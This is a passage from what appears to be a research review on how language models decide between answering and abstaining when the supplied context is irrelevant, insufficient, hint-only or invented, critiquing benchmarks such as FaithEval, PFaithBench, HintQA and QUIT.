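That conclusion is too broad, because PubmedQA also has yes-or-no questions, and GPT-3.5 abstained on essentially all of them when given random passages. The PubmedQA prompt listed "yes", "no" and "Unanswerable" as the permitted replies, whereas the BioASQ prompt had an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no", which ruled out abstaining, followed by an instruction to answer "Unanswerable" if not sure.

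Wen and colleagues did test this wording, using yes-or-no questions with the passage removed. The table shows how often each model abstained with and without the instruction to answer "yes" or "no".

| Model | PubmedQA | BioASQ | QASPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flan-T5-XL | 0% → 84.0% | 0% → 80.0% | 0% → 92.8% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30.3% → 50.3% | 2.8% → 55.7% | 0.5% → 21.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 89.5% → 83.3% | 10.7% → 54.2% | 28.4% → 8.9% |
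| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 77.7% → 48.1% | 36.4% → 29.3% | 97.8% → 43.1% |

Flan-T5 went from never abstaining to abstaining on at least 80% of the questions in every dataset, so its apparent inability to abstain came from one sentence in the prompt. GPT-3.5 abstained less often on all three datasets, for no obvious reason, so no single wording was best for every model.

They also tested changing the abstention string alone, which the 2023 comparison of notices did not do. Replacing "Unanswerable" with "maybe" lowered Vicuna's abstention rate on PubmedQA from 89.5% to 9.0% and GPT-3.5's from 77.7% to 70.9%. But "maybe", like "None", can also be a genuine answer.

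### What the failures looked like

Wen and colleagues read samples of 20 questions that GPT-3.5 answered when it should have abstained. On BioASQ, about 90% of the sampled answers were correct even without a passage. A tester would count these as over-answering, although a user might be glad to have them.

GPT-3.5 probably got some of these answers right by luck rather than from memory. When it received random passages and mostly answered "no", its accuracy was 33%, which suggests that the true answer is "yes" for about two-thirds of the questions. Over the whole dataset, GPT-3.5 correctly answered about 81% of the questions it attempted without a passage, by calculation from its accuracy and abstention rate. That is better than always saying "yes", so it did use some knowledge from training. But when the researchers replaced a key word, such as "decreased", with its opposite in some of the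 questions it had failed, GPT-3.5 still said "yes".

The QASPER failures are harder to justify. In about half of them, the question referred to "they", "this study" or "the models", and GPT-3.5 answered without enough information to identify the study. Roughly another 30% were general questions such as "What is a soft label?", which a model can answer without the paper.

The experiment also showed that a higher overall score does not always mean a model is making better use of the context. On SQuAD 2.0, Mistral's token F1 rose from 38.5 to 43.1 when random passages replaced the right ones. Mistral could no longer answer the answerable questions, but it abstained on 84% of the unanswerable ones, up from 25%, and each of those abstentions earned full marks.

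### Removing only the answer

A random passage is easy to recognise as irrelevant. *FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024) uses passages that are harder to dismiss, which GPT-4o rewrote with as few changes as possible so that they no longer supported the answer. One passage gives the shares of Dallas commuters who carpooled and used transit in 2015, but the question asks about 2009. This part of the benchmark has about 2,400 questions from ten datasets. A second model checked the rewritten passages, and human annotators then reviewed them, with over 98% agreement.

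The prompt told models to use only the information in the context and to answer "unknown" if the context held none. These are the abstention rates for seven of the 18 models, first counting only the word "unknown" and then counting a wider list of phrases.

| Model | "Unknown" only | Wider list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 62.1% | 63.0% |
| GPT-4o | 59.7% | 59.9% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 54.6% | 54.8% |
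| Llama 3.1 70B | 47.9% | 49.1% |
| Mistral 7B | 29.0% | 39.5% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 13.4% | 15.4% |
| Phi-3-medium | 7.4% | 25.3% |

GPT-3.5 had abstained on 99% of answerable SQuAD questions when the passage was random. The prompts and questions are different here, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but the drop to 13% is very large. The wider list made little difference to the best models but more than tripled the rate for Phi-3-medium. Because the list includes the word "not", some ordinary answers may have been counted as abstentions.

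Scores also varied by dataset. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 70.4% of the rewritten SQuAD passages and 22.8% of those from SearchQA, whose questions come from the quiz show *Jeopardy!*. Models can probably answer many of those questions without the passage.

Ming and colleagues report that asking for step-by-step reasoning helped, and that the best model reached 71.8%. Their prompt asked for the brief answer first and the reasoning afterwards, so the reasoning could not have guided the answer. The scorer accepted any reply that mentioned the abstention string, and a longer reply has more chances to mention it, so some of the gain may come from the scoring.

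These scores are from 2024. In a more recent test on SQuAD 2.0, *SAGE-QA* (2026) found that frontier models answered 8.5–11.3% of the unanswerable questions, while open-weight models without extra training answered 28.9–51.1%. Gemini had a higher overall exact match than Claude because it matched the reference on 283 more answerable questions, mostly due to differences in wording, although it also answered 138 more questions that it should have declined.

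Ming and colleagues also tested models on the original passages. Phi-3-medium answered 75.8% of the questions correctly with those passages and correctly abstained on 7.4% with the rewritten ones. But these separate averages don't show how often a model got both versions of the same question right.

### Two contexts for one question

Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, built their benchmark, PFaithBench, around that measure. Each item has one question, its answer, a sufficient context and an insufficient one. One question is when Massachusetts first required children to be educated in schools. The sufficient context mentions private schooling "since the beginnings of compulsory education in Massachusetts in 1852". The insufficient one stops after "compulsory education" and is otherwise identical.

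PFaithBench has 3,344 items in four sets:

| Set | Items | How the insufficient context was made |
|---|---|---|
| Several passages needed (HotpotQA and 2WikiMultihopQA) | 1,000 | An irrelevant passage replaced one of the supporting passages |
| One passage (SQuAD) | 762 | A language model removed or blurred the answer |
| True contexts (ConFiQA) | 791 | The same |
| False contexts (ConFiQA) | 791 | The same, starting from a passage that supports a false answer |

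Two postgraduate students checked the passages that the language model had rewritten, and rejected between a fifth and a quarter of them. Evidently, readers can still recover the answer fairly often after automatic removal, so an experimenter who skips this check will count some well-supported answers as over-answering.

The prompt told models to answer only from the contexts. The models could reason at any length, then had to give either a final answer or "I don't know". Another language model compared each final answer with the reference answer.

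The paired score is the share of questions on which the model answers correctly with the sufficient context and abstains with the insufficient one. A looser version accepts any answer, right or wrong, with the sufficient context. The invented results below are for ten questions, each asked with both contexts.

| Invented model | Correct, sufficient context | Abstained, insufficient context | Average of the two | Paired score |
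|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers, and knows every answer | 10 | 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Always abstains | 0 | 10 | 50% | 0% |
| Answers five questions both times, declines the other five both times | 5 | 5 | 50% | 0% |
| Reads properly on seven questions, answers the other three both times | 10 | 7 | 85% | 70% |

The models that always answer or always abstain average 50% and get zero on the paired score. The two separate columns are enough to identify them. The third model looks balanced in those columns, and only pairing reveals that it ignores the context and abstains based on the question alone. But a paired score above zero doesn't prove that a model reads the context. A model that could answer every question without the context, but abstained at random with 50% probability each time, would score about 25%.

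### Results on PFaithBench

Zhang and colleagues tested 39 models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, counting a model's "thinking" and "non-thinking" modes as two models. All have open weights, and the newest are from April 2026. The table shows results for eight of them, averaged over the four sets.

| Model | Over-answering | Over-abstention | Correct, sufficient context | Paired score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
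| Qwen3.5-9B, thinking | 17.3% | 8.6% | 78.4% | 64.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 23.0% | 7.5% | 76.5% | 57.6% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 16.9% | 18.1% | 67.5% | 55.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, non-thinking | 27.9% | 6.4% | 78.5% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 32.6% | 7.7% | 72.8% | 49.5% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, thinking | 56.6% | 2.1% | 81.4% | 33.8% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.2% | 48.4% | 37.9% | 32.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, thinking | 84.7% | 1.0% | 69.5% | 10.7% |

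Qwen3.5-9B in thinking mode had the best paired score of the 39 tested. The published averages show that over-answering was the more common error in 34 of the 39, although the paper's text says 35. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this comes from training, because reinforcement learning often rewards correct answers and treats an abstention as a wrong one. That is plausible, but they didn't compare models trained with and without such rewards.

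These models' average scores are somewhat lower than they would be with ordinary documents, because for a quarter of the questions the sufficient context supports a false answer. Llama 3.3 70B had a paired score of 26.3% on those questions and 64.7% on the SQuAD questions.

The paired score should also be reported with the two error rates. Qwen3.6-27B in thinking mode and Olmo 3 7B have nearly the same score, but the Qwen model answers more than half of the questions it should decline, while the Olmo model declines almost half of the questions it should answer.

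Zhang and colleagues emphasize that paired scores are lower than the separate ones. Some of this is arithmetic, since a model can't get both versions right more often than it gets either one right. For every model in the table, multiplying the percentage correct with the sufficient context by the percentage of abstentions with the insufficient one gives the paired score to within two points. For Qwen3.6-27B in non-thinking mode, for example, this gives 78.5% × 72.1%, or about 57%, and the actual score was 55%. The paired score therefore adds little to the two separate rates for these models. The paired contexts are still valuable, because they rule out the possibility that the unanswerable questions were harder or on different topics.

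Thinking mode increased over-answering in ten of twelve comparisons. Qwen3.6-27B's rate rose from 27.9% to 56.6%. On the signal detection measures described earlier, its sensitivity d′ fell only slightly, from about 2.1 to 1.9, while its criterion c rose from 0.5 to 1.1. The increase therefore came mainly from a weaker tendency to abstain, and only slightly from a poorer ability to tell the contexts apart. In Qwen3.5-9B, however, over-answering fell from 32.1% to 17.3%.

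### Over-answering and leaked knowledge

Zhang and colleagues use the term "internal knowledge leakage" for cases where a model gives the reference answer even though the context no longer supports it. Every model leaked to some extent, and within most families the larger models leaked more, as expected if they remember more. Zhang and colleagues conclude that over-answering is closely associated with leakage.

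By the paper's averages, though, leakage accounts for only 15–41% of over-answering, depending on the model family. In the remaining cases, the model's answer did not match the reference, but in the set with false contexts it could still have come from memory. One passage in that set states that the singer Camila Cabello's native language is Catalan. After the rewriting removed that sentence, Llama 3.3 70B answered "Spanish". The measure would not count this as leakage because the reference answer was "Catalan", so it misses some answers that come from memory.

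This method can also count answers that come only partly from memory. The Cabello passage still said that she was born in Havana, and Llama inferred Spanish from that in its written reasoning. The model combined a clue in the passage with general knowledge about Cuba, though Zhang and colleagues present this as typical leakage.

The same problem probably affects questions that need several passages. Suppose the question is where the composer of *A German Requiem* died. One passage names Brahms as the composer, and another states that Brahms died in Vienna. Replacing only the first passage makes the context insufficient, but a model that learned in training that Brahms wrote the piece can still get "Vienna" from the second.

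In one of their experiments, after training only on questions with sufficient contexts, Llama 3.1 8B answered almost every question, whatever the context. With insufficient contexts, its answers matched the reference answer 53% of the time on the questions that need several passages, 30% on the true ConFiQA contexts and 13% on SQuAD. Clues left in the contexts could explain the 53%, but so could the model's memory. A closed-book run on the same questions would help separate these explanations.

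### Training on matched pairs

Zhang and colleagues also trained models to abstain, and in one case the model decided by the type of question because it had learned which dataset usually called for abstention. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on sufficient contexts from datasets whose questions need several passages and on insufficient contexts from SQuAD. The model then over-answered on 63.4% of the multi-passage questions and over-abstained on 61.7% of the SQuAD questions. When they swapped the sources, the errors swapped too, and the model over-abstained on 95.6% of the multi-passage questions and over-answered on 83.2% of the SQuAD questions.

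Training on both contexts for each question raised the paired score from 30.0% to 61.0% on the questions that need several passages and from 39.5% to 75.3% on SQuAD. A test has the same weakness as the training data if its answerable and unanswerable questions come from different sources, because a model can then score well by recognising the source.

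## Contexts that hold only hints

Some passages narrow down an answer without stating it. "Brahms died in the city where Beethoven and Schubert died" doesn't mention Vienna, so a model has to remember where Beethoven or Schubert died. A correct answer then depends on both the passage and memory, and can't be attributed to only one of them. In an accidental case from the previous section, Llama 3.3 70B inferred Camila Cabello's native language from a sentence about Havana.

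A model can answer "Vienna" by combining the hint in the passage with a linking fact it remembers, that Beethoven died in Vienna. It can also recall the target fact, that Brahms died in Vienna, without using the hint. A tester wants to see the first, but the reply is the same in both cases.

### How researchers make and rank hints

Mozafari, Jangra and Jatowt (2024), in *TriviaHG*, built the dataset behind most of this work, with 160,230 hints for 16,645 trivia questions. They meant the hints for people, who would then work out answers for themselves. The process had four steps:

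1. Microsoft's Copilot, a chatbot that searches the web, answered each question. The researchers dropped the question if the answer was wrong.
2. Copilot wrote ten hints, with an instruction to leave the answer out.
3. A program reduced all words to their dictionary forms and deleted any hint that shared a word with the answer.
4. A second program deleted hints that closely resembled the question.

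The leak check in step 3 is weak. For example, one hint for the winner of the 2018 men's volleyball championship, Poland, gives the team's official language as Polish. The researchers call this a leak, but the program would probably miss it because "Polish" and "Poland" have different dictionary forms.

Step 4 removes hints about the fact in the question, so the remaining hints describe the answer in other ways. Annotators typed each of 950 Copilot hints into Google, looked at the results for five seconds, and reported finding the answer for 77% of them. That figure is probably too high, because the annotators had also rated the hints for relevance and so knew what they were looking for. Even so, many of these hints seem to identify the answer without the question.

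The researchers rank hints by convergence, which measures how far a hint narrows down the possible answers. A language model lists candidate answers to the question and then judges which of them the hint fits. Convergence is 0 if the hint doesn't fit the correct answer. Otherwise:

Convergence = 1 − (number of candidates that fit − 1) / number of candidates

*Exploring Hint Generation Approaches in Open-Domain Question Answering* (Mozafari, Abdallah and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with 11 candidates for the question of which US city has a neighbourhood called Little Havana. The scores below follow from that list.

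| Hint | Candidates that fit | Convergence |
|---|---|---|
| The only major US city founded by a woman | Miami | 1.00 |
| Known for its Art Deco historic district | Havana, Miami | 0.91 |
| Often at risk from hurricanes | Havana, New York, Houston, Miami | 0.73 |
| The largest city in Florida | None | 0 |

The last hint is false, because Jacksonville is larger, and the score rightly discards it.

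A hint works only if the reader has heard of the answer. In the TriviaHG study, six people could answer 19 of 100 questions unaided and 67 with hints. With hints, they correctly answered 96% of the questions whose answers had heavily viewed Wikipedia pages, but only 36% of those with obscure answers.

### Answering from hints in HintQA

In a 2024 study, Mozafari, Abdallah and colleagues built HintQA, a system that uses hints as the supplied context. Llama 2 70B wrote ten hints per question without being given the answer. In one version, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on TriviaHG. They removed hints in which the model had left a blank where the answer should be, but describe no other check for leaked answers. They then joined between two and ten hints into a passage.

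A much smaller model, LLaMA-7b, read the passage. Its prompt included an instruction to answer "according to the following context" but no option to abstain. The table gives its results on TriviaQA in percent, first without worked examples and then with five. The last column is based on a language model's judgments of whether replies were correct.

| Context | Exact match | Judged correct |
|---|---|---|
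| Passage from BM25, a keyword search | 0 → 38.2 | 34.2 → 40.5 |
| Passage written by Llama 2 70B | 0 → 41.3 | 47.3 → 52.6 |
| Hints from the fine-tuned model | 0 → 54.6 | 55.0 → 58.1 |

Exact match was 0 without examples because the model replied in sentences. Adding examples raised the judge's scores by only 3 to 6 points, so they mostly taught the model the format.

Hints beat BM25 passages 55% to 38%, but a model ten times the reader's size wrote the hints from memory. The comparison is therefore partly between that model's memory and a search engine, and it doesn't show that hints are easier to ground answers in. With a neural search method and a second model to re-sort its results, passages reached 53.9% exact match on TriviaQA, nearly closing the gap. On Natural Questions, these passages beat the hints 25.6% to 20.7%.

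The best TriviaQA score also came from hints sorted by convergence. Calculating convergence as TriviaHG defines it requires the correct answer, which a working system wouldn't have. The advantage from sorting was probably small, because another reader, T5-3b, did slightly better with seven unsorted hints (38.5%) than with seven sorted ones (38.1%).

The comparison also has no closed-book answers, which is a bigger gap. In the experiment by Cuconasu and colleagues, Llama 2 models of about this size correctly answered 37–56% of TriviaQA questions with no passage. Many of the correct answers in HintQA could therefore have come from the reader's memory of the target fact.

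### The Little Havana prompts

The HintQA appendix prints the full prompts for the Little Havana question, which show how the same reader handled three contexts.

| Context | Reply without examples | Reply after five short examples |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved passage on Houston's business districts | The context does not mention such a neighbourhood | Houston |
| Passage by Llama 2 70B, which wrongly describes a Little Havana in the Bronx | New York, specifically the Bronx | New York |
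| Five hints about Miami | Miami | Miami |

The first reply about Houston is a good abstention, and the model produced it although nobody had offered it the option. After the examples, it gave a wrong answer in one word. The five examples help to explain why:

| Question in the example | Answer shown | Does its passage support the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Who sings "Does He Love You" with Reba McEntire? | Linda Davis | Yes |
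| Where do the Great Lakes meet the ocean? | The Saint Lawrence River | No, it covers ocean conservation |
| When does the *My Hero Academia* film come out? | July 5, 2018 | Yes |
| What is the smallest prime above 30? | 31 | No, it defines products of three primes |
| Who plays Letty in *Bring It On: All or Nothing*? | Francia Raisa | No, it concerns a different Letty |

Three of the five example passages lack the answer, but the examples give one anyway. In a prompt with a NO ANSWER option, the answer to those three would have been NO ANSWER. Instead, they show the model that every question gets a short answer, whatever the passage contains.

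The three unsupported answers don't fully explain "Houston", though. They are correct and come from outside the passage, so a model that had learned from them would have answered "Miami" from memory. LLaMA-7b instead picked the city the passage was about.

The Houston passage also contains the word "Miami", in a list of cities with tall skylines. A program that classified passages by searching for the answer string would have counted this one as containing the answer.

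These prompts illustrate a possible failure but don't measure how often it happens. They cover one question and one old model. The hint prompt also used a different set of five examples, so the contrast between "Miami" and "Houston" doesn't isolate the effect of the hints. Both sets include a question about which sport uses the "Harvard Rules", but the answer given is "Rugby" in the prompt for generated passages and "American football" in the prompt for hints.

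### Inferential Question Answering

*Inferential Question Answering* (Mozafari, Zamani and colleagues, 2026) added an abstention option and a control for the reader model's prior knowledge, both of which HintQA lacked. Its dataset, QUIT, has 7,401 questions and 2,405,325 passages made entirely of hints.

The hints came from TriviaHG and from *WikiHint* (2024), a smaller set that people wrote. The human-written hints narrowed down the answer better, with an average convergence of 0.73 against 0.57, and leaked it about as much. The researchers built QUIT as follows:

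1. They discarded a question if a model trained to recognise equivalent answers found any word in its hints that matched the correct one.
2. They kept the five hints with the highest convergence.
3. They asked six models each question with no context, and set it aside if any of them answered correctly. They ran this check three times.
4. They made a passage from every possible selection of the five hints in every possible order, which gives 5 + 20 + 60 + 120 + 120 = 325 passages per question.
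5. Three of the six models tried to answer from each passage. If at least one succeeded, the passage counted as "fully relevant", and otherwise as "partially relevant".

The test and development sets contain only questions that all six models failed in step 3. The training set contains questions that at least one model could answer.

The labels in step 5 record whether a small model succeeded, not whether the passage gives enough evidence. Two passages with the same hints in a different order can get different labels, and one lucky guess gets a passage labeled "fully relevant".

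### The reader prompt

The prompt has a NO ANSWER option and a limit on length. The table gives its wording, with the last condition partly paraphrased.

| Wording | Function |
|---|---|
| "You are an assistant that answers questions based on the provided context." | Grounding instruction |
| "You just answer questions with exact answers." | Limit on form |
| "You do not use sentences as the response." | Limit on form |
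| "Use the context to answer the question under conditions:" | Grounding instruction, repeated |
| "1. Answer should not be sentences. It should be some words." | Limit on length |
| "2. Do not generate "sorry" or "I cannot ..." sentences; instead, use "NO ANSWER"." | Abstention string |
| "3. Do not generate explanations, reasoning, or full sentences—only provide the exact answer." | Ban on reasoning |
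| 4. The model should reply with NO ANSWER and nothing else if the answer "cannot be guessed from the context". | Condition for abstaining |

The word "guessed" lets a model answer without being certain. For example, a model that has narrowed the answer down to two cities can pick one and still be following the prompt. The prompt also allows the model to reply NO ANSWER, but none of the five worked examples that follow has that reply.

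The examples also show how loosely the hints relate to the question. In one, the question is which season the shrub *Mahonia japonica* flowers in. The passage describes the coldest season, with snow, short days and hibernating animals, and the answer is "Winter". The passage doesn't mention a plant, so it gives no evidence about when this one flowers. A model can get the answer without knowing anything about the shrub, by naming the season described and assuming that it answers the question.

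Results from search engines fit this reading. BM25 ranked a fully relevant hint passage in its top 100 for only 0.57% of the test questions, compared with 88% on Wikipedia. Keyword search fails on QUIT because the questions and their passages share almost no words.

### Results by model

Three of the six models from step 3 served as readers. The scores are exact match in percent.

| What the reader received | Llama 3.2 1B | Gemma 3 4B | Qwen 3 8B |
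|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the question's 325 passages in turn, counting any success | 40.7 | 90.2 | 62.5 |
| Hints merged from five relevant passages, chosen by a ranking model | 20.3 | 50.4 | 34.3 |
| Hints merged from five passages found by search and re-ranked | 5.0 | 15.3 | 12.4 |

The top row is an upper bound, as Mozafari and colleagues say, but a loose one, because the reader had 325 tries. If each try had a 1% chance of success and the tries were independent, a reader would succeed at least once on 96% of questions. Many passages contain the same hints, so the tries aren't independent and the real inflation is smaller. The middle row, where the reader had one try, is a better estimate of how well these models answer from hints. In that row, Gemma 3 4B answered about half of the questions correctly.

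The bottom row could have been a good test of abstention. For about 70% of the questions, none of the five passages belonged to the right question, so the reader model had only hints for other questions and usually should have replied NO ANSWER. But the study reports no abstention rate, and exact match counts both NO ANSWER and an invented name as failures. Gemma's score of 15.3% therefore doesn't show whether it abstained sensibly on most of the remaining questions or almost never abstained.

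The researchers also conclude that models built for reasoning have no advantage on this task, because Qwen 3 8B did worse than the smaller Gemma. But the prompt banned reasoning in the reply, so the comparison is a poor test of that claim. The two models may also differ in how many of the described people and places they have memorized.

### Whether the filter isolates use of the context

Step 3 removes the questions that a model can plainly answer from memory. If a reader fails a question unaided and then gets it right with hints, the hints probably contributed. But a failed closed-book answer doesn't establish the researchers' stronger claim that none of the readers can answer the questions from parametric knowledge alone.

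To test what such failures mean, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, took questions that models had answered wrongly without context and supplied only the first token of the correct answer, letting the model continue. Across 16 open models, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors on answers of two or more tokens. For Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 4B, two of the readers above, it corrected 40–50%. A random first token lowered accuracy, so the improvement didn't come merely from giving the model a starting point.

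A correct first token also reveals part of the answer, so it could have made some of the corrected answers easier to guess. Sok and colleagues report evidence against guessing as the main explanation, since the models could also solve most of the corrected questions when they reasoned at length and had several attempts. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) likewise found that thinking before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly.

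QUIT's filter required six models to fail, so its questions are probably harder than the average question a model misses closed-book, and a cue may help models recall a smaller share of the answers. Still, a hint could help a model much as the first token did. Given "the only major US city founded by a woman", a model might reach Miami through the linking fact, using the passage as evidence. Or the hint might just make "Miami" more likely and so prompt the model to recall Little Havana, in which case the passage serves only as a cue.

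Each model also had more tries with hints (325 in the top row of the results) than without context (a few, during filtering). Some of the gain would probably appear if the model had 325 tries with no passage.

Three more runs would make the result easier to interpret:

- **Equal tries:** ask the question without context as many times as with it, at a setting that makes replies vary.
- **No question:** give the model the hints and ask only what they describe. If it scores as well as before, the test measures how well models solve riddles.
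- **Swapped hints:** ask about Little Havana with hints that describe Houston. "Houston" would show that the model names whatever the hints describe, and "Miami" would point to memory.

### Sufficient context

Whether a hint passage can support an answer depends on how much a reader may add to it. Joren and colleagues define a context as sufficient for a question if some answer is plausible given the information in it. The definition doesn't require that answer to be correct, so a passage that supports a false answer is also sufficient. A context is insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory, or if the question needs specialised knowledge that the context doesn't provide.

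In one of their examples, the question is which country Ali lives in, and the context says only that Ali lives in Paris. This is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding the hint that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient, though it never mentions France. The reader has to know that Marseille is in France and that no train runs there from Texas.

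In another example, the context is that Bob's mother was born in New York, and the question is where Bob was born. This context is insufficient, because inferring Bob's birthplace from his mother's is a guess. By this standard, "the capital city of this country is Paris" is enough to identify France. "The only major US city founded by a woman" is harder to classify, because people will disagree about whether identifying the city takes specialised knowledge. A passage that clearly describes Miami is still insufficient for the Little Havana question if it doesn't mention Little Havana. Most QUIT passages would probably be insufficient for the same reason.

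To apply the definition at scale, Joren and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Pro the question, the context and one worked example. The prompt told it to list the steps needed to reach an answer, including any hidden assumptions, work through them, and then output 1 for sufficient context or 0 for insufficient. On 115 pairs that people had labelled, Gemini was right 93.0% of the time, compared with 80.9% for checking whether the correct answer appeared in the context. That simpler check would not work for hints, because it would class every leak-free hint passage as insufficient and the Houston passage as sufficient.

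Some insufficient contexts still helped models answer. One question asked who first voiced the character whose series includes *Mickey's Safari in Letterland*. The context described the title as a video game and separately mentioned that Walt Disney voiced Mickey Mouse. It never linked the game to Mickey's series, but a model could easily make that connection. Another question asked which role an actress in the film *Claudine's Return* had played in *Married... with Children*. The context listed the film's actresses, but the model had to supply the role from its training. In other cases, the context only clarified an ambiguous question.

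How often this happens is uncertain. The 35–62% range in the first section relies on automatic labels. On the 52 pairs that people labelled insufficient, GPT-4o was right 23% of the time and four other models were right 8–10% of the time. Those 52 pairs used different, deliberately hard questions, but the 35–62% range may also be higher because the automatic rater wrongly classed some contexts as insufficient.

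### Answers from memory that change with the passage

*DisentQA* provides a more direct measurement of what hints do to memory. As the first section mentioned, its models give one answer from the passage and another from memory. These are the accuracies of an 11-billion-parameter model's answers from memory on 1,365 questions:

| Passage | Correct answers "from memory" |
|---|---|
| None | 31.1% |
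| Random | 30.2% |
| Original, with a false name in place of the answer | 44.7% |
| Original | 74.9% |

Copying can explain the last row, because in training the two answers were identical whenever the passage was unedited. In the third row, accuracy was almost 14 points higher than with no passage. The researchers suggest that the model had learned to use hints that remained in the edited passages. For example, one edited passage credits John Locke with the Pietà, the statue of David and scenes on the ceiling of the Sistine Chapel. It never names Michelangelo, but the description fits only him.

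Part of that gain depends on answers the model had seen in training. On test questions whose answers hadn't appeared in training, the gain was smaller, with accuracy rising from 7.4% with no passage to 12.7% with the edited one. Versions of the model with less varied training did worse with edited passages than with none, because they tended to give the false name as the answer they remembered. A model may therefore need training to use hints when a false answer is also present.

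Questions that a tester has classed as unknown to the model may therefore become answerable from memory once the passage mentions the right surroundings.

### When NO ANSWER is the right reply

The prompt determines whether a model should abstain when the context only hints at the answer. The table shows how three possible rules apply to the question of where Brahms died.

| Passage | Answer only if the passage states it | Answer if the passage and common knowledge settle it | Answer if it can be guessed |
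|---|---|---|---|
| "Brahms died in the city where Beethoven and Schubert died." | NO ANSWER | Vienna | Vienna |
| "Brahms died in a Habsburg capital on the Danube." | NO ANSWER | NO ANSWER | Vienna or Budapest |
| "This city has the Schönbrunn Palace and a giant Ferris wheel, the Riesenrad." | NO ANSWER | NO ANSWER | Vienna |
| "Brahms died in a European city." | NO ANSWER | NO ANSWER | Unclear |

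The rule in the second column is the easiest to score and suits a system that must be able to quote its source, but it counts sensible inferences as over-answering. The rule in the third column is closest to the definition of sufficient context and to what most users would want. The QUIT prompt uses the rule in the last column, which almost never requires NO ANSWER. If a prompt includes only the instruction "use the context", it doesn't specify which of these rules applies, so a tester can't fairly call either reply to the first passage a mistake.

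Under the third column, the right reply also depends on the model. Joren and colleagues say a model should ideally answer when the context and its parametric knowledge are together enough, but their label is based only on the question and context. A model that hasn't learned where Beethoven or Schubert died should reply NO ANSWER to the first passage, even though a better-informed reader could answer from it. Counting this reply as over-abstention would penalise the model for correctly reporting that it lacks the information.

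Testing the linking fact separately would deal with this. Besides the hint item, a tester can ask "In which city did Beethoven die?" and ask the target question several times with no context. The score then depends on the results:

| Target fact recalled unaided? | Linking fact known? | How to score the hint item |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Either | Leave it out, since a correct answer could have come from memory |
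| No | Yes | A correct answer is good evidence that the model used the passage, and NO ANSWER is over-abstention |
| No | No | NO ANSWER is correct, and a correct answer is probably a guess or a memory that the hint released |

Exact match scores the wrong answers "Budapest" and "Paris" both 0, though only "Budapest" fits the hint about a Habsburg capital. The candidate lists used for convergence already record which answers fit each hint, so a tester could use them to report how many wrong answers were consistent with the passage. This would separate models that misjudged a clue from those that ignored it.

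## Documents about invented facts

A model that fails a question closed-book may still recall the answer when a passage contains a cue. Invented facts avoid this problem because they aren't in the training data. Asked where an invented person died, a model can only find the answer in the passage, guess it or abstain.

By themselves, invented documents measure how well a model reads. To measure the influence of memory, a tester also needs real documents that differ from the invented ones only in names and values. The table shows such a pair for the Brahms question, with an invented composer and invented towns.

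| | Real version | Invented version |
|---|---|---|
| Answer present | "Johannes Brahms died in Vienna in 1897." The reply "Vienna" could come from the passage or from memory. | "Anselm Torvick died in Marrowen in 1883." The reply "Marrowen" can only come from the passage. |
| Answer absent | "Brahms's First Symphony had its premiere in Karlsruhe in 1876." The reply "Vienna" points to memory. | "Torvick's First Symphony had its premiere in Pellimar in 1862." Any town is a misreading or a guess. |

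Suppose that when the answer is absent, a model over-answers on 30% of questions about real facts and 12% of those about invented facts. Memory can't explain the 12%. If the two versions differ only in how familiar their facts are, the other 18 points measure the influence of memory. *SynthWorlds* (Gu, Bhat and colleagues, 2025) does the equivalent subtraction for accuracy, and calls a model's score on the real version minus its score on the invented one the "knowledge advantage gap".

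### Imaginary passages and a "None" option

In *LLMs’ Reading Comprehension Is Affected by Parametric Knowledge*, Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2024) used invented facts to test GPT-4, LLaMA 2 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and two versions of GPT-3.5, all of which are now old. They took 50 simple questions that ChatGPT answered correctly from memory and used its answers as one-sentence passages, such as "Mary Wollstonecraft fought for women's rights."

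For the imaginary set, the researchers replaced Wollstonecraft with "the Zogloxians" in the passage and the question. A third set kept the real name but gave a false answer. They used ChatGPT to help with the rewriting, and checked and edited every item themselves.

The prompts had no worked examples. All of them asked for a short answer copied from the text and used "None" as the abstention string:

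| Models | Limit on form | When to reply "None" |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, first prompt | "Shortest possible answer please." | No single span of the text answers the question |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, second prompt | The shortest possible answer, as "an exact span extracted from the text" | The same, with "and nothing else" added |
| LLaMA 2 and Mixtral | The minimal span, "word for word" | The answer is not in the context |

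Every model scored almost perfectly on plain statements in the imaginary set, and slightly better on those in the true set. GPT-4's token F1 on the false set fell below 70 with the first prompt but barely changed with the second. The second prompt requires an exact span, which rules out most answers from memory and may explain the difference.

The published scores also depend on a retry rule. Basmov and colleagues rejected any reply that was neither "None" nor a phrase from the passage, and let the model try again up to 15 times. If a passage gave the Deutsche Mark as Germany's current currency, they would have rejected the reply "the euro". The scores on the false set therefore probably understate how often the models answered from memory, though the researchers report the same trends without the rule.

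### Hypothetical statements

The researchers then kept the question "What did the Zogloxians fight for?" but rewrote the passages so that they no longer answered it. The two conditional passages below are shortened.

| Form | Passage | Correct reply | Results on the imaginary set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | The Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | Women's rights | Almost perfect for all |
| Negated | The Zogloxians did not fight for women's rights. | None | Good for all but Mixtral |
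| Unlikely | It is unlikely that the Zogloxians fought for women's rights. | None | Good for GPT-3.5, worse for the others |
| Modal | The Zogloxians might have fought for women's rights. | None | Very large drop for all |
| Conditional, "if" part | If the Zogloxians had fought for women's rights, society might be more equal. | None | Very large drop for all |
| Conditional, "would" part | In a progressive society, the Zogloxians would have fought for women's rights. | None | Very large drop for all |

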